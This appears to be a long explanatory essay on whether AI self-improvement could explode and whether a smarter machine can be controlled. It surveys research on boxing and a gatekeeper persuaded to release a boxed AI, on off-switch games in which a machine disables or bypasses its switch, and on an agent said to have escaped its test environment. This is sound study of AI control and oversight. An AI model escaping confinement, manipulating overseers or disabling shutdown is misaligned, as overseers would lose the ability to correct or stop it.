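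Thorstad's point about intelligence and computing power depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers's argument does. Ord gives the example of chess, where the same progress by programs is linear when measured in rating points and exponential when measured in the odds of winning. Thorstad has a stronger case when he asks for evidence, because estimates of λ and β for AI research are recent and rather poor.

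The most prominent attempt to draw a conclusion from them is Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has the computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day. That is enough for the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than today's.

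To find out whether such a workforce would keep accelerating, Chan and colleagues use r, the "returns to research effort", which they define as λ/β. It differs from the quantity called p here, which Ord calls r. Both r and p exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2.

The estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research institute Epoch AI. Their central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. In two of the three subfields, then, the data are compatible with an r below 1, at which progress fades.

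Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes p about 1.39. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a first doubling of 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace of software improvement, and find that nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now. They assume that AI does all the research, that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

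A λ of 1.40 should raise suspicion, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which should keep λ at 1 or below, as Ord assumes. One possible explanation is that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from more computing power, since both grew together. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimates of r too high. If r stays the same but λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and p is 1.28, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. An r below 1 would matter far more, because progress would not accelerate at all.

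Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting published authors, which can miss people in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, and including them might raise r. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize".

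Chan and colleagues list three further frictions besides diminishing returns: limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time however many researchers there are. A theoretical study they cite found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the friction from resistant tasks, but nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation. They expect that after 2028 there will be too little new internet text to sustain current progress. Systems can still learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers, but fewer answers in biology can be checked this way.

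### Computing power as a brake

Adding researchers helps little if they have to wait for computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is. Labour and computing power are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, as when a careful researcher gets the same result from fewer experiments. They are complements if neither is much use without the other. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

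If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The feedback loop eventually adds nothing, and p falls back to 1 − β. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since in that case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

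Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during that time, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From these data, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes computing power and labor strong substitutes.

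They then assumed instead that researchers need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly, yet companies devoted a larger share of their spending to computing. Under this assumption, σ is about zero, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations therefore either allow for an explosion or practically rule it out, depending on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The result that allows for an explosion is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. In one of the paper's checks, a different method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. They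 warn that if this ratio changed much over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

An intermediate value of σ would not necessarily make people safe. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses such a case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* If σ is 0.83 and the two inputs start with equal weight, unlimited AI labour on a fixed stock of chips multiplies research effort by at most about 32. The chips would eventually become a bottleneck, but this could happen after several years' worth of progress had been made in a few months.

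On the other hand, compute can prevent an explosion even if σ is exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes a calculation in which compute accounts for about two thirds of research output, according to an automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Only the remaining third responds to extra AI labour, which divides the effective returns by three and brings them below 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems fair.

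### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start on the next one. Ord argues that the generation time, which is how long each system takes to build the next, largely determines whether growth could approach a vertical asymptote.

Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, computers would become infinitely fast after four years. Ord doesn't regard this as a forecast. Faster chips have required more and more labour and money, and a factory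 can't start making a new kind of chip immediately.

If the generation time stops shrinking, A can still grow extraordinarily fast, but it always stays finite. Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 2, A goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after two years to 3,263,442. In the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time in six-month units, A would instead reach infinity after three months, before the first generation was complete.

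Ord states the general result as a singularity theorem. Let Tₙ be the time that turn *n* takes and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. There is a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grow beyond every limit.

A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, so A can become infinite in a finite time only if the loop repeats infinitely many times within that time. The total gain must also grow without limit. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level before the time runs out.

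The gains don't have to get bigger to produce an asymptote. If each generation takes half as long as the last, a constant gain of 1 per generation is enough. But if the generations take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no asymptote, however much each generation improves on the last.

Growth can be super-exponential, eventually outpacing every exponential, without reaching infinity at a particular date (an asymptote). In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every p above 1 produces an asymptote, which makes super-exponential growth and growth with an asymptote look like the same thing. Ord thinks super-exponential growth without an asymptote is more realistic, because training, testing and manufacturing all seem to need some minimum time. For example, if AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, growth would keep accelerating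 but would not reach infinity on any date.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also treats training time as one of the two main obstacles, along with limited computing power, but suggests plausible ways around both. For instance, companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, or find ways to train faster. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way. He sketches an explosion in which progress starts as a human-speed exponential, accelerates as machines take over the research and generation times fall, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off.

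Even if AI growth has no asymptote, that is little comfort to anyone trying to keep control. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. A minimum generation time guarantees people some time to inspect each system before the next one arrives. But if each generation is a much bigger jump than the last, they may get little practice on systems of intermediate ability before they face a very powerful one.

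### The time that experiments take

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that the physical world limits how fast progress can happen. He points out that a hypothesis becomes knowledge only after somebody has tested it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A more intelligent scientist wastes less time on bad hypotheses but still has to wait for the results of the good ones. Luuk therefore expects a "slow explosion", with major breakthroughs in physical technology taking months or years.

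Luuk simulated agents that search for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents are more likely to choose the best hypothesis available, but every agent needs the same time to run a test. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. An agent that chose the best hypothesis 90% of the time was at most 8.9 times as fast as one that chose it 10% of the time, close to the theoretical limit of nine.

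These results illustrate the argument but do not show whether it is right, because Luuk assumed that intelligence could not shorten a test. A clever scientist might devise a quicker test, or run a thousand at once in an automated laboratory. People who fear a fast takeover may also reply that existing knowledge is enough to cause a catastrophe. Luuk acknowledges this view, and thinks restricting what AI systems can do and know would help even if the view is partly right.

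He also makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can run quickly and in parallel. Because AI research is mostly digital, his argument is weak evidence that machines would be slow to become superintelligent, but stronger evidence that a superintelligence would need time to develop new drugs, materials or weapons. Some AI experiments are still slow. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more.

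### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen once AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough, while people still do part of the research, to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress would then keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips. For software progress, this is the same as p being above 1 at the present level of A.

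Cunningham and colleagues split the loop into three links: how much software progress a company gets from extra research effort, how much more capable AI becomes as software improves, and how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable. They multiply the strengths of these links, and the product has to exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return on effort is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and put the effect of better software on that scale at about 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would therefore have to make AI research at least 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents came into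 use. They conclude that the loop probably does not sustain itself yet, though the figure has been rising and could pass the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold still lies ahead.

The gap between 9% and 15% is well within the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every part of the process is counted. With that estimate and everything else the same, the threshold would drop to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the threshold rises if research effort has been growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which is some evidence that it has. The studies are also less independent than they look, since Parker Whitfill is an author of this one, the study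 of compute bottlenecks and the estimates of r.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues think "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing, training becomes about twice as efficient, and further progress then depends on the other. They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could rapidly get better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, while improving at law or medicine no faster than before.

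Ord gives a more general reason for caution. Whether growth approaches an asymptote depends on the whole curve, and slow growth now can precede much faster growth later. Without strong assumptions about the curve's shape, no one can tell from measurements over a limited period whether an explosion is under way. Ord still counts a reading above or below the threshold as some evidence, and he recommends also tracking how the reading changes and how far generation times can fall. Outsiders can't do much of this at present. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI systems as researchers.

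## Arguments and proofs: whether a smarter machine can be kept under control

Having time to inspect each new machine helps only if people can recognise a dangerous one, or stop one they have misjudged. Good made everything depend on the machine being docile but said little about how engineers would make it so. Later writers proposed many methods, which Bostrom sorted into two groups in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his scheme.

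Capability control limits what the machine can do. Its operators might isolate it, run it on poor hardware or poor data, make it depend on rewards they control, or install tripwires that shut it down automatically. Motivation selection shapes the machine's goals. Engineers might write ethical rules into it, train it to stay within set limits, or give it a procedure for finding better moral rules than theirs. They might also extend a mind that is already benign, such as a human one.

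### Limiting what the machine can do

The engineer Eric Drexler expected superhuman machines and thought people could use them safely. In Vinge's account of his view, keepers would confine the machine with rules or physical barriers and examine its results before using them. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with only a narrow data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

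At that ratio, the captive lives through a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, during one week outside. If its keeper takes a minute to read a message and reply, the captive waits almost two years.

The long wait also limits the captive. At a minute per exchange, the keepers can send at most 10,080 replies in a week, so the captive has millennia to think but little new evidence to consider. The keepers could also run the machine for one second, giving it less than twelve days of thought, then stop it and study its answer for a month. Vinge's example therefore works only if the machine runs without a break, thinking is enough to find a way out, and the keepers act on advice they haven't fully understood. The captive mind must also keep working properly and want to leave, although Vinge himself expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

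Vinge called a human-level mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and considered it the milder case. A strongly superhuman machine would also think better than people do. Vinge doubted that speed alone could achieve this, just as he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Pausing a strongly superhuman machine would help much less than pausing a weakly superhuman one, because a month might not be enough for its keepers to find the flaw in a plan they couldn't fully understand.

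*Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a boxed machine with no arms or network connection might still send radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its circuits. More plausibly, it might persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years, tested this in 2002 by playing a boxed AI in a typed conversation, and the volunteer playing the gatekeeper agreed to release him. Yudkowsky didn't publish the conversation, and one volunteer's decision is weak evidence of how trained staff would respond, but a superintelligent machine might also be more persuasive than a human.

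Keepers can close these holes only by giving up some of the benefits they built the machine for. Vinge thought rules would fail because of a similar trade-off. Any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He was predicting how companies and governments would behave, and he could be wrong if they agreed not to build unrestricted machines.

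### Shaping what the machine wants

A machine with the right aims wouldn't need to be confined, but an instruction can have an easy solution that nobody wanted. Bostrom's examples, which Agar repeats, include a machine that carries out "make us smile" by paralysing people's facial muscles. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that rewards have a different weakness, because the machine might not trust people to deliver them, or might worry that people would fail to notice it had done the job.

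These examples assume that the machine pursues its goal exactly as its makers wrote it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers have less control than that, because nobody writes an aim into a modern AI system. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and the system can acquire whatever aims produce good scores in training. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Agar makes a similar point with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so engineers could not learn from the failure as they usually do.

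The comparison with evolution shows that training for behaviour can fail to instil the aim behind it, but it is weaker evidence of how far a system's aims will differ from the intended ones. Engineers can, to some extent, examine a system's reasoning, test it deliberately and retrain it after it has gone wrong, none of which was possible in natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable enough system can behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Their claim is about present methods, so a better understanding of how training shapes aims could make it out of date.

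Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers stop giving machines fixed aims. In his proposal, a machine would try to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. He and his colleagues had already expressed part of this idea in a mathematical model of an off switch. The best-known mathematical argument against our being able to control a smarter machine is about checking the machine before anyone runs it.

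### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can correctly predict, for every machine, whether it will harm people, even given the machine's code and the situation it is in. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, in every case, whether a given program will stop or run for ever. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, running for ever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". The first program's result for the second would be wrong in either case.

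The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it always answers correctly whether running the program on the input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T only computes, cut off from the world, so it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
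4. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. The same trick works for every T and I, so the checker solves the halting problem.
6. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

For example, T could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. A program that runs T and then does harm is dangerous only if there is such a number, so a perfect harm-checker would settle the question.

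To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and receive any input from the world. Checking the machine would then be as hard as checking all programs, so containment, which they define as stopping the machine exactly when it would do harm, is impossible to compute. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, overstates the theorem.

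The theorem rules out a checker that correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless. It still allows a cautious checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program harmless. Such a checker would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many useful programs it rejects, which the proof doesn't establish.

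In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge object to the word "every", because people want to check particular machines. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved that some complicated software, including an operating system, meets its specification.

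A later result about one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. A busy beaver is a very simple machine, with a fixed number of internal states, that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers had failed to prove that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge dealt with all the remaining machines, using methods suited to each, and so proved that the record holder was the champion. The result also gives reason for caution, since the proof came 35 years after two researchers had found the champion, and five-state machines are tiny compared with any AI system.

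Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a machine meant to solve epidemics or poverty can't be restricted in this way. CSER replies that solving hard problems doesn't require running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle.

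Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from essentially the same theorem. Because no general method can check arbitrary finished models, they want engineers to build alignment into the design, along with a guarantee that the machine always stops after finitely many steps. The guarantee would remove one obstacle to checking, but a machine could still do a lot of damage before it stopped. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on Rice's theorem, which extends the argument to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. This doesn't answer CSER's reply, because Rice's theorem is also about arbitrary programs.

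Alfonseca and colleagues became more careful in their claim. An earlier version of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible in principle, while the published abstract says this only of "total containment". They also allow for approximate checkers with a small but positive error rate. A low average error rate may not offer much protection if a machine can choose its own plans, because it might pick one of the rare plans that the checker gets wrong.

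The practical obstacles to verification are more serious than the theorem. Engineers lack the mathematical definition of harm and the model of the machine's environment that they would need to prove a machine harmless. They would also have to reason about a network of billions of numbers that nobody designed piece by piece. CSER concedes that complex systems may be very hard to predict in practice and considers this a great potential source of risk.

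### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks control fails for reasons well beyond the halting problem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he complains that researchers work on the control problem without first showing that it has a solution. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and argues that it can't do so completely.

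He illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway, which makes a foolish order dangerous. A car that serves the passenger better also makes more of the decision itself. It might look for a safe place to pull over, or work out that the passenger probably wants a toilet. At the other extreme, under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good, so the passenger is no longer in charge.

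This conflict is real, but it doesn't establish that people must lose control altogether. A passenger can let the car choose where to stop and keep a switch that overrides it. Yampolskiy also needs the premise that partial control isn't good enough. He accepts that people can make AI safer, and even that a simple noughts-and-crosses program can be fully verified. But he argues that society won't accept partial safety where human extinction is possible, so he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

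His standard is reasonable for a risk that people run repeatedly. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. The standard is less reasonable as a test of whether control is worth attempting, since cutting a risk from 50% to 1% is a large gain, and people might reduce it further as they learn. A proof that the hardest case has no solution also wouldn't show that the easier cases have none. Yampolskiy replies that progress will eventually force everyone to face the hardest case, which assumes that nobody will stop AI development before then.

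Yampolskiy quotes an older objection by Yudkowsky, who thought it rash to declare friendly AI impossible. Such a claim covers every design anyone could think of, so a single success would refute it. Yudkowsky also said that when he called something impossible, he had always meant "I can't see any way to do that", not that he could prove it from certain premises. At the time, he thought it more likely that the problem had a solution but nobody would find it soon enough. His later book with Soares is much more pessimistic about the methods in use, but it doesn't prove that no method could work.

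### An off switch that a machine has reason to keep

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a machine would resist being turned off because it could not achieve its aim once off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues tested this in a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action can take it without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

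Suppose the action would be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. The robot's choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for a human who knows which case it is: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the human allows the action only when it is good. The robot keeps the switch working, without a special rule about obeying, because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a fully rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if the robot is 90% confident that the action is good, the expected value is 7 for acting and 9 for waiting.

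If the human blocks a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*, waiting in the original example is worth 6 − 14*e*, which stays above zero until she is wrong 43% of the time. At higher error rates, the robot would switch itself off, which is at least safe, but a more confident robot would react differently.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot bypasses her |
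|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what its operator wants has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to disable its off switch. That is a problem if the robot is wrong about what she wants. But sometimes a machine should prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

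Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the chance of error shrink as its cost grows, and describe the robot's belief by a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*,

where *s* is how strongly, on average, a rise in the action's value increases the human's chance of allowing it, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty strengthens the incentive, provided that her choices follow her interests. An expected value far from zero weakens it, because overruling the robot is then more likely to be a mistake. If the human pressed the switch at random, *s* would be zero, and the robot would have no more reason to respect the switch than to welcome a lightning strike.

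Engineers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want isn't much use. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so keeping a general-purpose machine uncertain enough to defer would make it lose more than a simple one. In the model, the human is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. A superintelligence would presumably have many other sources, and as it learned more about people, it would become less uncertain and have less reason to defer.

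### When the machine knows more than its overseer

The human in the original game knows whether the action is good for her, but a superintelligence would often know more about the consequences than she does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives both the human and the machine private information, and finds that the machine may then avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

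A medical case shows how this can happen. A machine has a scan that the doctor can't see, and only the doctor knows whether the patient has an allergy. The scan is equally likely to be alarming or borderline, and the patient has a 50% chance of having the allergy. Treatment is worth +10 without the allergy. With the allergy, it is worth +5 if the scan is alarming and −20 if it is borderline.

If the machine always waits for permission, the doctor can't tell the two scans apart. When the patient has the allergy, treatment is worth −7.5 on average, so she blocks it, and the policy is worth 5 overall. The machine can do better by treating without permission when the scan is alarming and waiting only when it is borderline. The doctor then knows that a request means a borderline scan, and the policy is worth 6.25, which makes it the best one for everyone, including the patient.

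The machine could avoid this by telling the doctor what is on the scan. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also shows that limited communication can make a machine defer less, because messages can make new joint strategies worthwhile. More communication never lowers the best achievable outcome, but it can reduce human control, which matters to people who value control for its own sake.

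*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a machine that estimates people's preferences from what they communicate, and reaches a conclusion close to the original one. The machine never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the machine leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences, and even then it may disable it.

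In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to secure obedience without depending on uncertainty. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or shut it down, doesn't shut itself down for no reason, builds only successors that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its task. Nayebi scores the machine separately for deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, in that order of priority. The scores are weighted so that a lower priority can never outweigh a higher one.

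For example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions if each task is worth between −1 and +1. Waiting for a person instead of acting raises the deference score from −1 to +1, a gain of 14 points. Waiting also leaves the switch usable, so it can't lower the second score. The other three scores could change by at most 8, 3 and 2 points, a total of 13, so the machine always scores higher by waiting than by bypassing its overseer. The medical machine would also wait in the case of the alarming scan, and the patient would sometimes miss a useful treatment.

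Nayebi proves the result exactly for a single decision, and extends it to machines that make many decisions and build successors. For these machines, the proof only limits the probability of failure, because they have to learn the scores. Obedience also does not necessarily make a machine beneficial. To prove a net benefit to people, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer presses the switch whenever letting the machine continue would be worse, but a person overseeing a superintelligence may be unable to judge when that is.

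Learning the scores is harder than combining them. In the single-decision version, the probability of failure stays low only if the learned scores are nearly right in every possible situation, including situations unlike any in training. Nayebi calls this an ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering enough data and generalising from it, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as the main reason to expect disaster. The proof shifts the disagreement to whether the scores can be learned accurately enough, but does not settle it.

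Nayebi also shows that if an attacker can modify the machine in any way, no program can always tell whether the modified machine will ever disobey, again because of the halting problem. But auditors can check safety over a fixed period in a reasonable amount of computing time. This is a useful answer to Alfonseca and colleagues, because keepers could approve a machine for a limited period and then check it again. The check still requires a formal description of what counts as unsafe.

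*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to overrule a machine as a disadvantage to almost any machine that regards its goal as settled. It accepts that the off-switch result can reverse this if the machine is uncertain about its goal and treats human decisions as evidence. It also discusses a 2016 result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that some learning methods can keep interruptions from teaching a machine to avoid them. The guarantee covers only those methods, and only in the limit as learning continues indefinitely, so it may not apply to a system that a company releases.

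### Letting AI align AI

If people can't specify good aims or judge a superintelligence's decisions, perhaps slightly less capable machines can help them. OpenAI adopted such a plan in 2023, when it announced that it would build a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on alignment. People would align the first system, which would help align a better one, and so on. Safety research could then speed up along with the rest of AI research instead of being limited by the pace of human researchers.

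The philosopher Nicholas Agar had made a more general version of the case. He agreed with Bostrom that a superintelligence bent on exterminating people would probably succeed, but said this was no reason to expect one. He distinguished unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. In 2016 nobody could build a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, but engineers knew roughly where the solution would come from. Nobody has a similar idea of how to fetch a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the past. Agar thought the control problem was like the battery problem, because he expected progress in AI to supply the solution. He concluded that delaying the research would delay the solution too.

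Agar's reason was that machines were much better at reasoning than at acting. Watson, the IBM program that won at *Jeopardy!*, could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but couldn't plan a visit. Agar expected machines to develop the ability to make and carry out plans gradually, which would give people time to make them friendly. Since then companies have worked hard to close that gap, and the agent that escaped its test environment in July 2026 could plan around obstacles. Gradual progress might still give engineers practice on imperfect agents. The comparison with batteries is weaker, because a battery doesn't behave differently when it's being tested, and a failed one can't prevent the next attempt.

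A chain of machines can also pass on errors. Suppose each system has a 99% chance of giving its successor the aims people intended, and nobody repairs mistakes. After 50 generations, the chance that the aims are still right is about 61%. With a 95% chance at each step, it falls to about 8%. This calculation underestimates the chance if later systems correct earlier faults, and overestimates it if the task gets harder at each step or if a system shares its successor's faults and so fails to detect them.

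Even if every link in the chain holds, people understand only the first system, more or less, and have to rely on its assessment of the second, and on the second's assessment of the third. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, doubts that this arrangement could count as control. He asks how people could control a system that they can neither understand nor predict. He thinks that a superintelligence might treat people well, but that it would control the future. He would rather build powerful tools that lack at least one of three properties: autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. An excellent medical program that can't act on its own could cure diseases without anybody having to trust a long series of machines.

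Yudkowsky and Soares object, more immediately, that a machine able to solve the alignment problem would already be capable enough to be dangerous, so people would need to align it before it could help. Supporters of the plan can answer that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to complete, but anybody can check the finished grid in a minute. An untrusted machine could therefore be useful as long as people examined its work. Alignment research may be harder to check than a sudoku, because a method can look sound and pass every test on weak systems but fail on a strong one. How far a weaker overseer can reliably check a stronger system is partly an experimental question, and researchers have begun to measure it on existing systems.

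## Experiments: whether weaker overseers can check stronger systems

No superintelligence exists to test, so researchers have a weaker AI model, or a person with limited time, supervise a stronger model. The overseer stands in for humanity. The researchers then compare the result with what perfect supervision would have achieved. They know the right answers, so they can tell when the overseer was wrong, which people overseeing a real superintelligence often could not do.

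### Learning from a weaker teacher

The OpenAI team behind the 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher also ran the best-known early experiment of this kind. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels, which showed how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

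PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student 75%, and an identical student trained on correct answers 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that gave the same answers as its teacher would score 0.

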